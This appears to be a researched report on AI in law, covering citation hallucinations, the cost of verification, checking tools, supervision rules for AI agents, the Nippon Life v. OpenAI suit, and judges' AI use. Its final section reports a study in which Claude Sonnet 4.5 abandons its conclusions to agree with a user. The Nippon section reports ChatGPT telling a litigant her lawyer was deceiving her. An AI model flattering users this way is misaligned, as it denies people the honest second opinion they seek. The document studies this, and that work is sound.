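A lawyer who tries to save time by checking only the answers that an AI tool seems unsure of may miss confident errors. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested AI tools' confidence on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15% and GPT-5.2 on 6.7%. The instructions probably made this worse by telling the models to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, though lawyers also like definite answers.

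### A brief with 60 citations

Suppose that a tool gets 2% of its citations wrong, each independently of the others, and that a brief has 60 citations. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If a lawyer checks every citation and catches nine errors in ten, 0.2% of the citations are wrong and uncaught, and the chance that at least one error remains is 1 − 0.998⁶⁰, or about 11%.

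A lawyer who catches nine in ten errors and files one such brief a month would still expect to file more than one brief a year with an error in it. To bring the risk below 1% per brief, she would have to catch more than 99 in 100 errors. The risk also depends heavily on the tool. At the rates that Liu and colleagues measured, the chance of at least one fabricated citation before any checking would be 52% with GPT-4o and 98% with GPT-5.1.

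If she needs eight minutes per citation to open the case, find the page, compare the quotation and read enough to see whether the case supports the point, she spends eight hours checking the brief and finds about one error.

Now suppose the supplier cuts the tool's error rate tenfold, to 0.2% of citations. The lawyer still needs eight hours to check each brief, but eight briefs out of nine have no wrong citations. She will spend about 67 hours checking per wrong citation. With so few errors to find, her automation bias is likely to grow.

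John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. These are self-reports, and students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show which causes which. But if finding errors keeps people checking, they will check less as AI tools make fewer errors.

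The better tool is still the better choice unless its reviewer stops catching errors altogether. Even without checking, it leaves the same 11% risk as the old tool with a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten. The worry is that suppliers will probably eliminate invented cases first, since they are the easiest to detect, leaving the errors that need the most attention to find.

In practice, errors also cluster, because one bad way of working produces many of them. In Flycatcher, 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, which would almost never happen if each citation had an independent 2% chance of being wrong. For a given error rate, clustering means that fewer briefs contain errors, but those that do contain many more. It also helps the checker, because a single fake is reason enough to check the rest. If the signer does not do that search, somebody has to pay for it. National Law Review's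 *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October Judge Failla ordered the lawyer who filed the false citations to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported them.

### Can software do the checking?

Lawyers catch some of the errors. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of real appeal briefs, all from before 2022, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. They then asked AI systems to find the errors, and compared the systems by the share of errors they found and the share of their warnings that were correct.

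A GPT-5 agent with access to a free case database and web search found 84.4% of the errors (recall), but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct (precision). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were correct.

The table gives a rough estimate of what this would mean for the brief with 60 citations. A larger share of the warnings would be false than in the test, because only one in fifty of the brief's citations is wrong, compared with about a quarter in the test. The estimate treats each warning as one citation and assumes that the lawyer spends eight minutes on each and always judges it correctly.

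| What the lawyer checks | Citations to read | Time | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None | 70% |
| Claude Code's warnings | About 5 | About 35 minutes | 36% |
| The GPT-5 agent's warnings | About 25 | Over 3 hours | 17% |
| All 60, catching nine errors in ten | 60 | 8 hours | 11% |

The first half hour of checking helps the most, cutting the risk roughly in half. Each further reduction takes hours. The planted errors may not resemble real ones, and newer models would presumably do better, but there seems to be little reason for a lawyer to skip that first half hour.

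A lawyer who checks citations with software should not stop there, because the software is weakest on some of the errors that people also find hard to catch. The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Part of the reason is that page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. The free database used in the test also lacked 132 of the correct citations, and the agent wrongly flagged a quarter of these. A firm with a subscription could give its software better data than a person without a lawyer can get.

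The software does much better when it is given the full opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models recent decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them, and asked whether the decision supported each claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. That score may be too high, since the researchers also used Gemini 3 Flash to help build the test.

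Across all seven models, the checkers wrongly marked as supported 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address, but only 4.3% of the claims it contradicted. Models did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited. They also sometimes accepted claims that were true in general but absent from the decision. In one example, the decision gave only the number of a traffic law, and the claim described the offence in plain English. Many lawyers would accept that claim too, so some of these errors are debatable. Only eight claims misled all seven models, which suggests running two or three different models and reading the claims on which they disagree.

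Neither test covers omissions. A checker that starts from the citations in a brief can't flag a case the brief never mentions. Software could search for missing precedents separately, but the lawyer would have to decide how far to trust that search.

A law school could also use Liu and colleagues' test to answer the question that the student experiments left open. It could give the same excerpts to practising lawyers, allow them a fixed time and count the errors they find. This would require little more than the lawyers' time and would show whether nine in ten is a fair guess.

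### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that because lawyers have strict duties of honesty and AI cannot assess whether its output is true, any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check by hand. He concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and reasons that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes.

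*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that lawyers have always had to check memos from juniors and reports from experts, so AI did not introduce the burden of checking. It argues that editing a mediocre draft is faster than writing from nothing, and that many litigators never read the cases they cite, so AI has only exposed an old problem. It also complains that Yuvaraj relies on outdated tests and has no data on how long anything takes. A reader replied in the comments that nobody used to spend an afternoon hunting for a case that does not exist, and that checking includes looking for whatever the AI left out.

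The disagreement is mostly about which checking counts. Suppose a lawyer takes 30 hours to write a brief by hand, including 12 hours finding and reading cases. With AI, she might spend three hours on instructions and edits and eight on checking citations, for a total of 11 hours and a saving of 19. If she also repeats the research to look for omissions, the total rises to as much as 23 hours and the saving falls to about seven.

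On these invented but plausible numbers, the paradox fails for errors of commission and comes much closer to holding for omissions. Better checking software would weaken it further, but Liu and colleagues found that newer models include more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to check. The speed gains in the student trials don't settle the matter, because the students had no licence to lose and may have checked much less than a lawyer who has to sign.

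Williams lists what a lawyer can do when fully checking AI output costs too much. She can turn down the task, do it without AI, pay for full checking anyway, use AI only for the parts she can verify, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. The professional rules allow all of these, though the last could leave her liable. Using AI only where she can verify the result is usually the best choice. For example, she might let it draft the section on a point she has argued many times, and do the research herself on a point that is new to her.

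### Will junior lawyers learn to check?

That advice assumes she has argued some points many times. In September 2026, Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, raised the problem of lawyers who lack that experience. In *Hill v. Foundation Media*, he asked the defendant's lawyers whether unchecked AI use had produced questionable quotations and a questionable citation in their brief. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) reports that he imposed no sanction but called the episode a "wakeup call". He warned that relying too much on AI may stunt young lawyers' development and eventually harm clients, and he suggested that firms consider having people write the first draft. He also cautioned clients against demanding AI-written briefs just to save money. His remarks on training are non-binding advice.

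The law firm Duane Morris describes the danger as circular, because firms rely on human reviewers to catch convincing errors while AI takes over the work that taught reviewers to recognise them. Mondaq's *What Does AI Mean For The Future Of Legal Writing?* describes an October 2026 panel that reached a similar view: an experienced lawyer may notice that an answer misstates a case or relies on outdated law, while a beginner may accept it because it reads well. This matters more because juniors already do much of the checking at many firms.

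In the trial by Bednar and colleagues, early AI use did no measurable harm to comprehension, which is somewhat reassuring. But the trial covered only a single set of tasks, and judgment takes years to develop. Its participants had already spent at least a year in law school. The researchers warn that lawyers may lose skills, or never develop them, if they don't learn "to sit with a hard question".

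Their results also partly conflict with the judge's suggestion. The students who used AI at the start did better, while some strong drafts finished without AI got worse when students revised them with it. A firm that only wanted the best brief by Friday might reasonably let a junior start with AI. Subramanian was concerned with the lawyer that junior will be in ten years, and for that it may be worth accepting a slower first draft. The best compromise is probably for juniors to do the research and form their own view before they see an AI answer, at least on the questions that teach them the most. They would then have something to compare the answer with, which a checker also needs to spot an omission.

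Firms could also train juniors directly in checking AI output. In the Indian survey, 71.1% of the students said they had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. A supervising partner could plant a few errors, including a missing precedent, in the AI drafts that juniors review, and tell them afterwards what they missed. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The planted errors would keep juniors alert when real ones are rare, and the firm would learn how many errors its reviewers catch. Someone would have to make sure every planted error was corrected before filing.

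## How can a lawyer supervise AI that acts on its own?

A lawyer can supervise AI that acts on its own mostly by deciding in advance what it may do. By the time anyone reviews its work, an AI agent may have emailed the client or changed a date in the firm's calendar, and the reviewer can only find out what went wrong. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), issued as Formal Opinion 2026-01, gives the example of an agent that responds when a new file opens. It drafts a reply to the other side's requests for evidence, emails it to the client, enters the filing deadline and updates the case records, all without a lawyer.

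A good final document also doesn't prove that the agent took the right steps to produce it. An agent might write a sound letter after opening another client's confidential file. It might also fail to mention that a document it needed was missing, and the lawyer may not be able to tell from the letter.

### One intake agent, step by step

Many law firms have a chat window on their website for potential clients. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208, 2026) considers what happens when an AI agent runs that window with the goal "engage a person to become a client". The agent can split the goal among sub-agents. One collects the person's information, another drafts an engagement letter (the contract between lawyer and client), and another enters the details in the firm's records.

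A tenant might tell a law firm's chatbot that her landlord has kept her deposit. If the firm already represents the landlord, it may immediately have a conflict of interest. Under Oregon's rules, a lawyer who receives "disqualifying information" from a prospective client, even through a chatbot, generally can't represent someone with opposing interests in the same dispute. Reviewing the chat later can't undo the disclosure, so the firm has to act before the conversation starts, for example by setting the agent to ask only for names until it has checked them against the client list.

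The tenant then asks whether it's too late to sue. A specific answer may be legal advice that no lawyer has seen, and a wrong one could cause her to lose the claim. The firm can block the answer and pass her to a person. A person might also notice signs, which a chatbot may miss, that she is too distressed to make a sensible decision about hiring a lawyer. Oregon's rules forbid soliciting someone in that condition.

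Next, the agent sends her an engagement letter as a step towards its goal. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what she reasonably believes, so the firm may now owe duties to a client its lawyers don't know about. The best place for an approval point is before the letter goes out, when a lawyer should read the conversation and decide whether the firm wants the case.

The agent also saves her details and a deadline for the claim. If the date is wrong, someone can correct it on Monday before it does any harm, but a mistake that nobody notices until the deadline has passed is very harmful.

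The Oregon State Bar advises firms to have the system notify a responsible lawyer automatically whenever such an exchange occurs. The lawyer, or trained staff, can then determine whether the person has become a client and whether to take the case. This is worth doing, but if nobody reads the notice until Monday, the tenant may have spent the weekend believing she had a lawyer.

### What Oregon, Alabama and California ask for

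The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version in May, after the state's Supreme Court asked the bar to address AI agents. Like the Oregon and Alabama documents, it applies existing conduct rules without creating new ones, but the three differ in how much they leave to the lawyer.

| | Oregon | Alabama | California |
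|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | Lawyer approval of autonomous actions is "prudent" | A documented human checkpoint before any action | Lawyer approval of every court filing; safeguards and human review before client information leaves the firm |
| What the agent may not do alone | Give legal advice | Give legal advice, or anything outside a written list of permitted tasks | Give legal advice, file documents or communicate with a court |
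| Afterwards | Prompt review of all its communications | Regular audits of its activity logs | Monitoring, and reassessment when the system changes |

Alabama's guidance is the strictest as written, but it is hard to follow literally. It calls for a human checkpoint before any action and also for a written list of tasks the agent may perform autonomously. If every action needs a checkpoint, the agent can't perform any task autonomously. A sensible firm will probably read the two provisions together and require approval only for important kinds of action.

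The time involved is a good reason to read it that way. Suppose an intake agent handles 300 enquiries a month and takes six actions on each. At 20 seconds per approval, someone would spend ten hours a month approving 1,800 requests, nearly all of them trivial, and would soon stop reading them. If one enquiry in ten leads to an engagement letter, a lawyer could instead review each of those 30 letters for ten minutes, which would take five hours.

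California's approach is the most practical of the three. It lists a few things that a lawyer must never leave to an agent, and for everything else it requires more oversight as the agent gets more autonomy. It does not set a numerical standard for how much more.

### Is an agent like a paralegal?

Under the ABA's Model Rule 5.3, a lawyer who directly supervises a non-lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional duties. She is responsible for a breach if she orders it, knowingly approves it, or learns of it in time to prevent or limit the harm and does nothing.

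The states don't agree on how this rule applies to AI. The Alabama State Bar treats AI as a non-lawyer assistant, to be supervised much like a paralegal. Oregon applies the rule to the company that provides the agent, according to *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar's blog. The lawyer must then check the supplier's credentials and security, which is useful but does not control what the agent does. California bases the duty to supervise agents on competence. This seems the cleanest solution, because it requires the lawyer to control the agent without treating it as a member of staff.

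Supervising an agent differs from supervising a paralegal in several ways. A paralegal who isn't sure whether to send a letter will usually ask, partly because she could lose her job over a mistake. She sends a few letters an hour, so a supervisor who spots a mistake in one can stop the rest, while an agent could send the same wrong letter to 50 people in a minute. By then, Rule 5.3's provision on learning of a breach in time to limit the harm is of little use. A paralegal also remembers being corrected, whereas an agent may behave differently after the supplier's next update. She can also explain why she did something. An agent can generate an explanation too, but it may not match what led to the action.

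In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) asks who counts as the supervising lawyer when an agent runs overnight. He also objects to a proposed comment on California's competence rule that would have made lawyers review and verify "any output" of AI. He argues that checking only the final document could miss errors in the intermediate steps, while checking every step would mean redoing the work by hand. Stephens works for Steno, which sells technology to lawyers, but his objection is a good one.

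The bar had already changed the wording by the time his column appeared in July. The June version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for professional judgment about all aspects of the technology's use but requires verification only of cited authorities. Lawyers could therefore use controls other than reading everything the AI produces. The proposed change to California's version of Rule 5.3 still covers only human assistants who use AI, and does not mention AI agents that work without a human assistant.

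### Controls that work before the agent acts

Software-enforced limits on what an agent can do are the most dependable control. A firm can instruct an agent not to email the court, but giving it no way to send email works even if it misreads its instructions. The State Bar of California tells lawyers to restrict an agent's access to email, client files and calendars, because an agent with access to the whole system could expose one client's secrets while working for another.

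National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, sorts tasks by colour. Agents may do green tasks, such as scheduling and organising documents. They may draft yellow tasks, such as research memos and demand letters, for a lawyer to check. They may not do red tasks, such as final settlement negotiations. The article places intake routing in green because it involves no legal judgment, and its example is an agent that only creates a folder and flags the enquiry for a conflicts check. Oregon's example shows how quickly intake can go beyond these steps. Firms would do better to sort individual actions by colour, so that creating a folder is green and sending an engagement letter is not.

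The same article proposes a firm rule that no agent may email a client, an opposing lawyer or a court until a human clicks to release the message. This is a good default, but the click is useful only if the lawyer can see what she needs to judge the message, such as the conversation that led to it and the files the agent used.

Activity logs record what the agent did but don't stop it from acting. A firm that reads a random sample each month can learn how often its agent makes mistakes and tighten the agent's limits if necessary. The logs can also help a lawyer show a court that she supervised the agent. But the Alabama State Bar warns that the opposing side may sometimes be able to obtain them in a lawsuit.

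The three bars pay little attention to undoing an agent's actions, though the ability to undo them makes it much safer to let the agent work alone. A firm could hold outgoing messages for an hour, keep old versions of every record, and let the agent add entries but not delete them. Its lawyers could then spend less time checking calendar entries, which are easy to restore, and focus on actions they can't reverse, such as sending a confidential document to the other side or giving advice that someone then acts on.

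### When no lawyer is involved

All of these controls need a lawyer to apply them. Millions of people now ask a chatbot directly about their legal problems, and the main laws restricting this are bans on practising law without a licence.

These bans are newer than the profession. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that in the early United States many places let almost anyone represent others in court. An 1842 New Hampshire law gave that right to every citizen over 21. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a party's unlicensed agent, explaining that the licensing law protected people from the ignorance of "pretenders". In 1917 the state banned corporations from providing legal services.

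A law firm can violate these bans through its own website. The Alabama State Bar warns that a chatbot may be practising law without authorisation if it gives visitors specific legal advice without a lawyer's review and without making clear that it is not a lawyer. The lawyer who put the chatbot on the site may be responsible. A lawsuit in Illinois concerns whether an AI developer can be liable in the same way.

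The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026. According to its complaint, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against it and later wanted to reopen the case. Her lawyer told her that the settlement was final. She then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had been "gaslighting" her, and the chatbot replied that he had. She fired her lawyers and made more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. Nippon says ChatGPT wrote all of them and that they included a made-up citation. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abetting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

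OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words, not a "person." OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT advances access to justice and can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. Nippon replies that it is suing the company, which trained the tool and is responsible for it.

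Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to have it both ways. That's a little unfair, since a self-help law book can also be useful without intending anything. But a book can't read Dela Torre's letters from her lawyer and tell her that he is deceiving her. Kalish writes that a friend who gave her the same help would clearly have broken the law.

Nippon's case against OpenAI was still pending in October 2026. The ruling may resolve less than people hope, because Nippon relies on an older Illinois law, written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 law on corporations, which looks like a better fit. If OpenAI wins because ChatGPT isn't a person, another plaintiff can still sue under the 1917 law.

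### Garfield.Law and the Mazur ruling

England has gone further in letting AI provide legal services but still holds a lawyer responsible for them. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, its first law firm to provide services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* lists its prices as £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action, and £50 for the documents that start a claim.

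The SRA first checked how the firm would control the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, which removes the best-known source of hallucinations. It takes each step only after the client approves it, and the firm had to monitor claims more closely during the launch. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

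Garfield needs the client's approval for each step, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A client such as a shopkeeper knows better than any solicitor whether a customer has paid, but she can't tell whether the claim form states the law correctly, so the solicitors have to catch legal errors through their own monitoring.

A few months later, a dispute about human staff cast doubt on this kind of arrangement. A law firm had hired another firm to recover unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, and an employee not authorised to conduct litigation handled the case. The High Court held that such employees could assist a solicitor but could not conduct litigation themselves, even under supervision. Doing so was a crime, though many firms had worked this way for years. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI* reports that the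 solicitors' professional body then questioned whether AI could lawfully make the key decisions in a case.

The Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026) reversed that ruling on March 31. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, held that an unauthorised person may do any litigation task on behalf of a solicitor who keeps responsibility for it. The solicitor must supervise properly, but how closely depends on the work. Some tasks need approval in advance, while regular meetings and checks on a sample may be enough for routine work. The SRA has since rewritten its guidance, and Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the regulator now accepts structured systems as a form of supervision alongside direct oversight of individual files.

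The case concerned people, so it does not settle what a solicitor may leave to software. But an AI-run firm is easier to defend under this ruling than under the one it replaced, because a solicitor no longer has to approve every routine claim, though she must still be in charge in practice. Lady Justice Andrews said that an offence still occurs if the unauthorised person is not really acting for the solicitor. By analogy, a firm that paid one solicitor to lend her name to 10,000 automated claims would be taking a risk.

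By contrast, the court confirmed that people who represent themselves can't delegate their litigation to an unauthorised person at all. They may get help with mechanical tasks, such as having a courier deliver a claim form. Software that writes and files the whole claim is harder to classify. But the court listed tasks that probably don't count as conducting litigation, including giving legal advice and writing letters to the other side. An AI service in England could therefore probably give people without a lawyer a good deal of help without coming close to committing this offence.

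### Access to justice and consumer protection

The case for allowing such services is that many people have no lawyer. Someone owed £300 won't pay a solicitor more than that to recover it, so the alternative to an AI claim is usually no claim. When it authorised Garfield, the SRA argued that it could not shut out innovations while so many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help. Birss had praised the firm on the same grounds before he decided Mazur. People without lawyers are also already using AI. Two studies that Kalish cites flagged AI writing in over 18% of their court filings.

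Defenders of the bans reply that people who need legal advice usually can't tell whether it is good. Bad advice can be worse than none if it persuades them to sue when they should have let the matter go. If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre is an awkward example for the access argument because she had a lawyer, whose answer was unwelcome, and the chatbot gave her a more pleasant one. Her filings also cost Nippon money, and no licensed lawyer had reviewed them.

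Supporters of access can answer that people ignored their lawyers and filed hopeless lawsuits long before chatbots, that courts have ways to deal with such lawsuits, and that lawyers benefit from a ban on their competitors. These points are fair, but they don't help a person who loses a good claim because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline. The public seems cautious too. Law360 describes a survey of more than 4,000 British and American consumers in which only 4% said they would trust legal AI on its own.

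Which side is right probably depends on the service. Garfield is close to the best case, since small debt claims are alike, the sums are limited and the system avoids case law. Even there, the cheap claims benefit creditors, and some of the people they sue may have no lawyer either. A tenant fighting eviction has much more to lose and a less predictable case. A general chatbot will try to help with both kinds of case, and with anything else. If Garfield gets a claim wrong, its client can complain to a regulator and pursue an insured firm, while a ChatGPT user who loses her case will probably bear the loss herself. Requiring an insured firm to stand behind any service that prepares court documents would raise prices somewhat, but Garfield already does this for £50 a claim.

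## How far may judges and arbitrators rely on AI?

Most courts that have written rules on AI let judges use it for research and drafting, as long as they make the decision themselves. Arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties choose instead of a court, work under a similar rule. The rule is hard to apply because a judge who starts from an AI draft may never work the case out for herself.

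A judge can reject a lawyer's mistaken argument, but her own mistakes bind the parties once she issues the order. The loser can appeal, but appeals are slow and expensive. Arbitration offers even less protection. In Quebec, for example, a court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

Lawyers have a strong incentive to look for fake cases in an opponent's brief, but less incentive to point one out in a ruling. The winner has little reason to mention it, and the loser would have to point out the mistake to a judge who may decide the rest of the lawsuit. Sometimes nobody is there to object. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) notes that US courts review millions of default judgments a year, and that in most of these the defendant never answered the lawsuit.

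Judges are penalized less often than lawyers. Rule 11 covers lawyers and parties but not judges, and people generally can't sue a judge for damages over a ruling. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but only Congress can remove one, by impeachment.

### What judges use AI for

In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges by email in December 2025, and 112 replied. Most of the judges in this survey, which Williams cites, had used an AI tool at work, but only 22.4% used one every week or every day. Legal research was the most common use, followed by document review at 15.5%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about uses, two said they used AI to draft rulings or other case documents, five to inform decisions, and two to make decisions, though the researchers didn't ask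 what those last two meant.

The true figures may be higher. Most of the judges sampled did not reply, judges may be reluctant to admit relying on AI, and several wrote that they didn't know whether their staff used it. About one judge in five formally bans AI in chambers (the judge's own office), while one in four has no official policy. One judge reported that a law clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version, in which 10 of the 11 cases cited were fake. Another judge doesn't use AI tools but receives research from a spouse who does, a situation that few chambers policies are likely to cover.

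In February 2026 Los Angeles County's court gave half a dozen civil judges an AI tool called Learned Hand, which summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, using samples of the judge's writing. The court requires the judges to review and edit each draft before adopting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). The tool is attractive because the court's caseload is heavy. The court has nearly 600 judicial officers and receives about 1.2 million cases a year, or some 2,000 each, according to a press release from Learned Hand, the company behind the tool.

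It is unclear how the California judges testing a new AI clerk are using it. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that a court spokesperson described tests only on motions that judges had already decided. The court's executive officer said the judges and their research attorneys mainly used the tool for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. The contract, worth about $314,000, allows testing on live cases and use on some criminal motions, including those that decide what evidence the prosecution may present. The court says it will not extend the tool beyond civil cases until its leaders are comfortable.

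The court would not say whether the parties know about the tests. Its policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. Since the judges in the pilot must edit every draft, that rule would presumably never apply to their rulings.

Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias but had published no results by May 2026. Motions that judges have already decided would make a good public test. The court could report how often the tool's draft reached the same result as the judge, and have a second judge read the motions where the draft and the judge differed.

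### The Wingate and Neals rulings

In summer 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued one of them on June 30, in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. MeriTalk reports that the opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made, included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and misstated the outcomes of those cases. The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors three weeks later. Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrators that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both his chambers and the school.

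On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations from four people who had nothing to do with the case. He replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked the court to clarify it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the original order.

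Both judges wrote that an early draft had gone out by mistake before the usual checks, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight." Neither explained how an unreviewed draft went out in his name. If their accounts are right, the usual checks might have caught the errors, but the two cases can't show how well they work on AI drafts.

Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of every case it cites. Neals had banned AI verbally and has now put the ban in writing, along with a stricter review process. Wingate's change is probably more useful because it can catch mistakes from any source, while the intern in Neals's chambers had already ignored the verbal ban. Checking citations still can't show whether an AI draft influenced the result.

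The two judges answered to Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who wrote to both arguing that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. When they replied, he praised their honesty, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The lawyers in *LNU*, by comparison, received fines and suspensions. Both judges removed the flawed rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them. This was reasonable, but it makes such mistakes harder to study, and marking the rulings as withdrawn would have served the same purpose.

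### Do judges follow the advice they get?

The best evidence comes from criminal courts, which used statistical risk scores long before generative AI. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, combines nine factors, such as age and criminal record, to predict whether the person will miss court or commit another crime.

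In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose in which of 1,891 cases the judge would see this score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the study as the first randomised field trial of its kind. When judges saw the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes as when they did not see it, both in releasing people who went on to offend and in being too strict with people who would not have offended.

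Judges followed the advice 70% of the time, but they would often have made the same decision without it, so its influence was smaller than that figure suggests. By a rough calculation, the trial could easily have missed a change of three or four percentage points in the error rate, but its results make a large effect in either direction unlikely.

It may even have been fortunate that the judges relied on their own judgment. A later analysis of the same trial found that the score's recommendations alone were wrong more often than the judges' decisions and called for cash bail too readily. Other algorithms might do better. In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a more advanced model could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The judges in their data released defendants with a 75%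 predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% predicted risk.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects and that there is no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score shrank over time, whereas people worried about automation bias would expect it to grow.

This is reassuring about risk scores, but less so about draft rulings. A judge who receives a risk score still has to consider the defendant and supply the reasons for her decision. A draft ruling already contains a conclusion and reasons, so she can adopt it without considering the defendant or reasoning through the case herself. The review also deliberately excluded research on AI that writes documents.

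The timing of the advice also matters. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, ran two experiments in which volunteers judged a series of defendants with help from a supposed AI system. When the advice was wrong, their verdicts became less accurate, especially if they saw it before making their own judgment. The volunteers were not judges, who have training and more at stake. Still, a tool that prepares a tentative ruling before the judge has read the papers gives its advice at the riskier time.

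### Does the better advocate win?

A judge should be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing the parties. But a side shouldn't win just because it has the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how AI judges handle this.

The study used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed, so either answer was defensible. Four AI models of differing ability wrote 1,200 arguments in all, covering both sides of the appeals. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model on different settings, then decided cases after reading one argument from each side. The advocates were assigned at random, so if the choice of advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time.

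The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to over 90% of the time. The large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the steadier judges, with averages of roughly 60% to 63%.

Some of this influence is legitimate, because a good advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. Advocates given the arguments from the real case won slightly more often against versions of themselves without them, so legal content had some effect. But the AI judges' rankings also differed from people's. They ranked GPT-4o as the least convincing advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so there isn't a firm human standard for assessing the models.

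The effect of argument order is harder to excuse, since the order has no legal significance. Reversing it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Ordinary randomness explains some of these changes, and might explain all of them for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest figure. Randomness can't easily explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time when it had no arguments to read, yet reversing the order changed 16% to 18% of its decisions.

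Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also much too agreeable in conversation. It switched sides in 11% to 18% of cases when it saw only an argument against its original conclusion, but in 55% to 66% when the conversation also included its own earlier answer. A judge who tests a draft by arguing with the chatbot may therefore get agreement instead of the second opinion she wanted. GPT-5.1 switched much less often, in 6% to 11% of such conversations.

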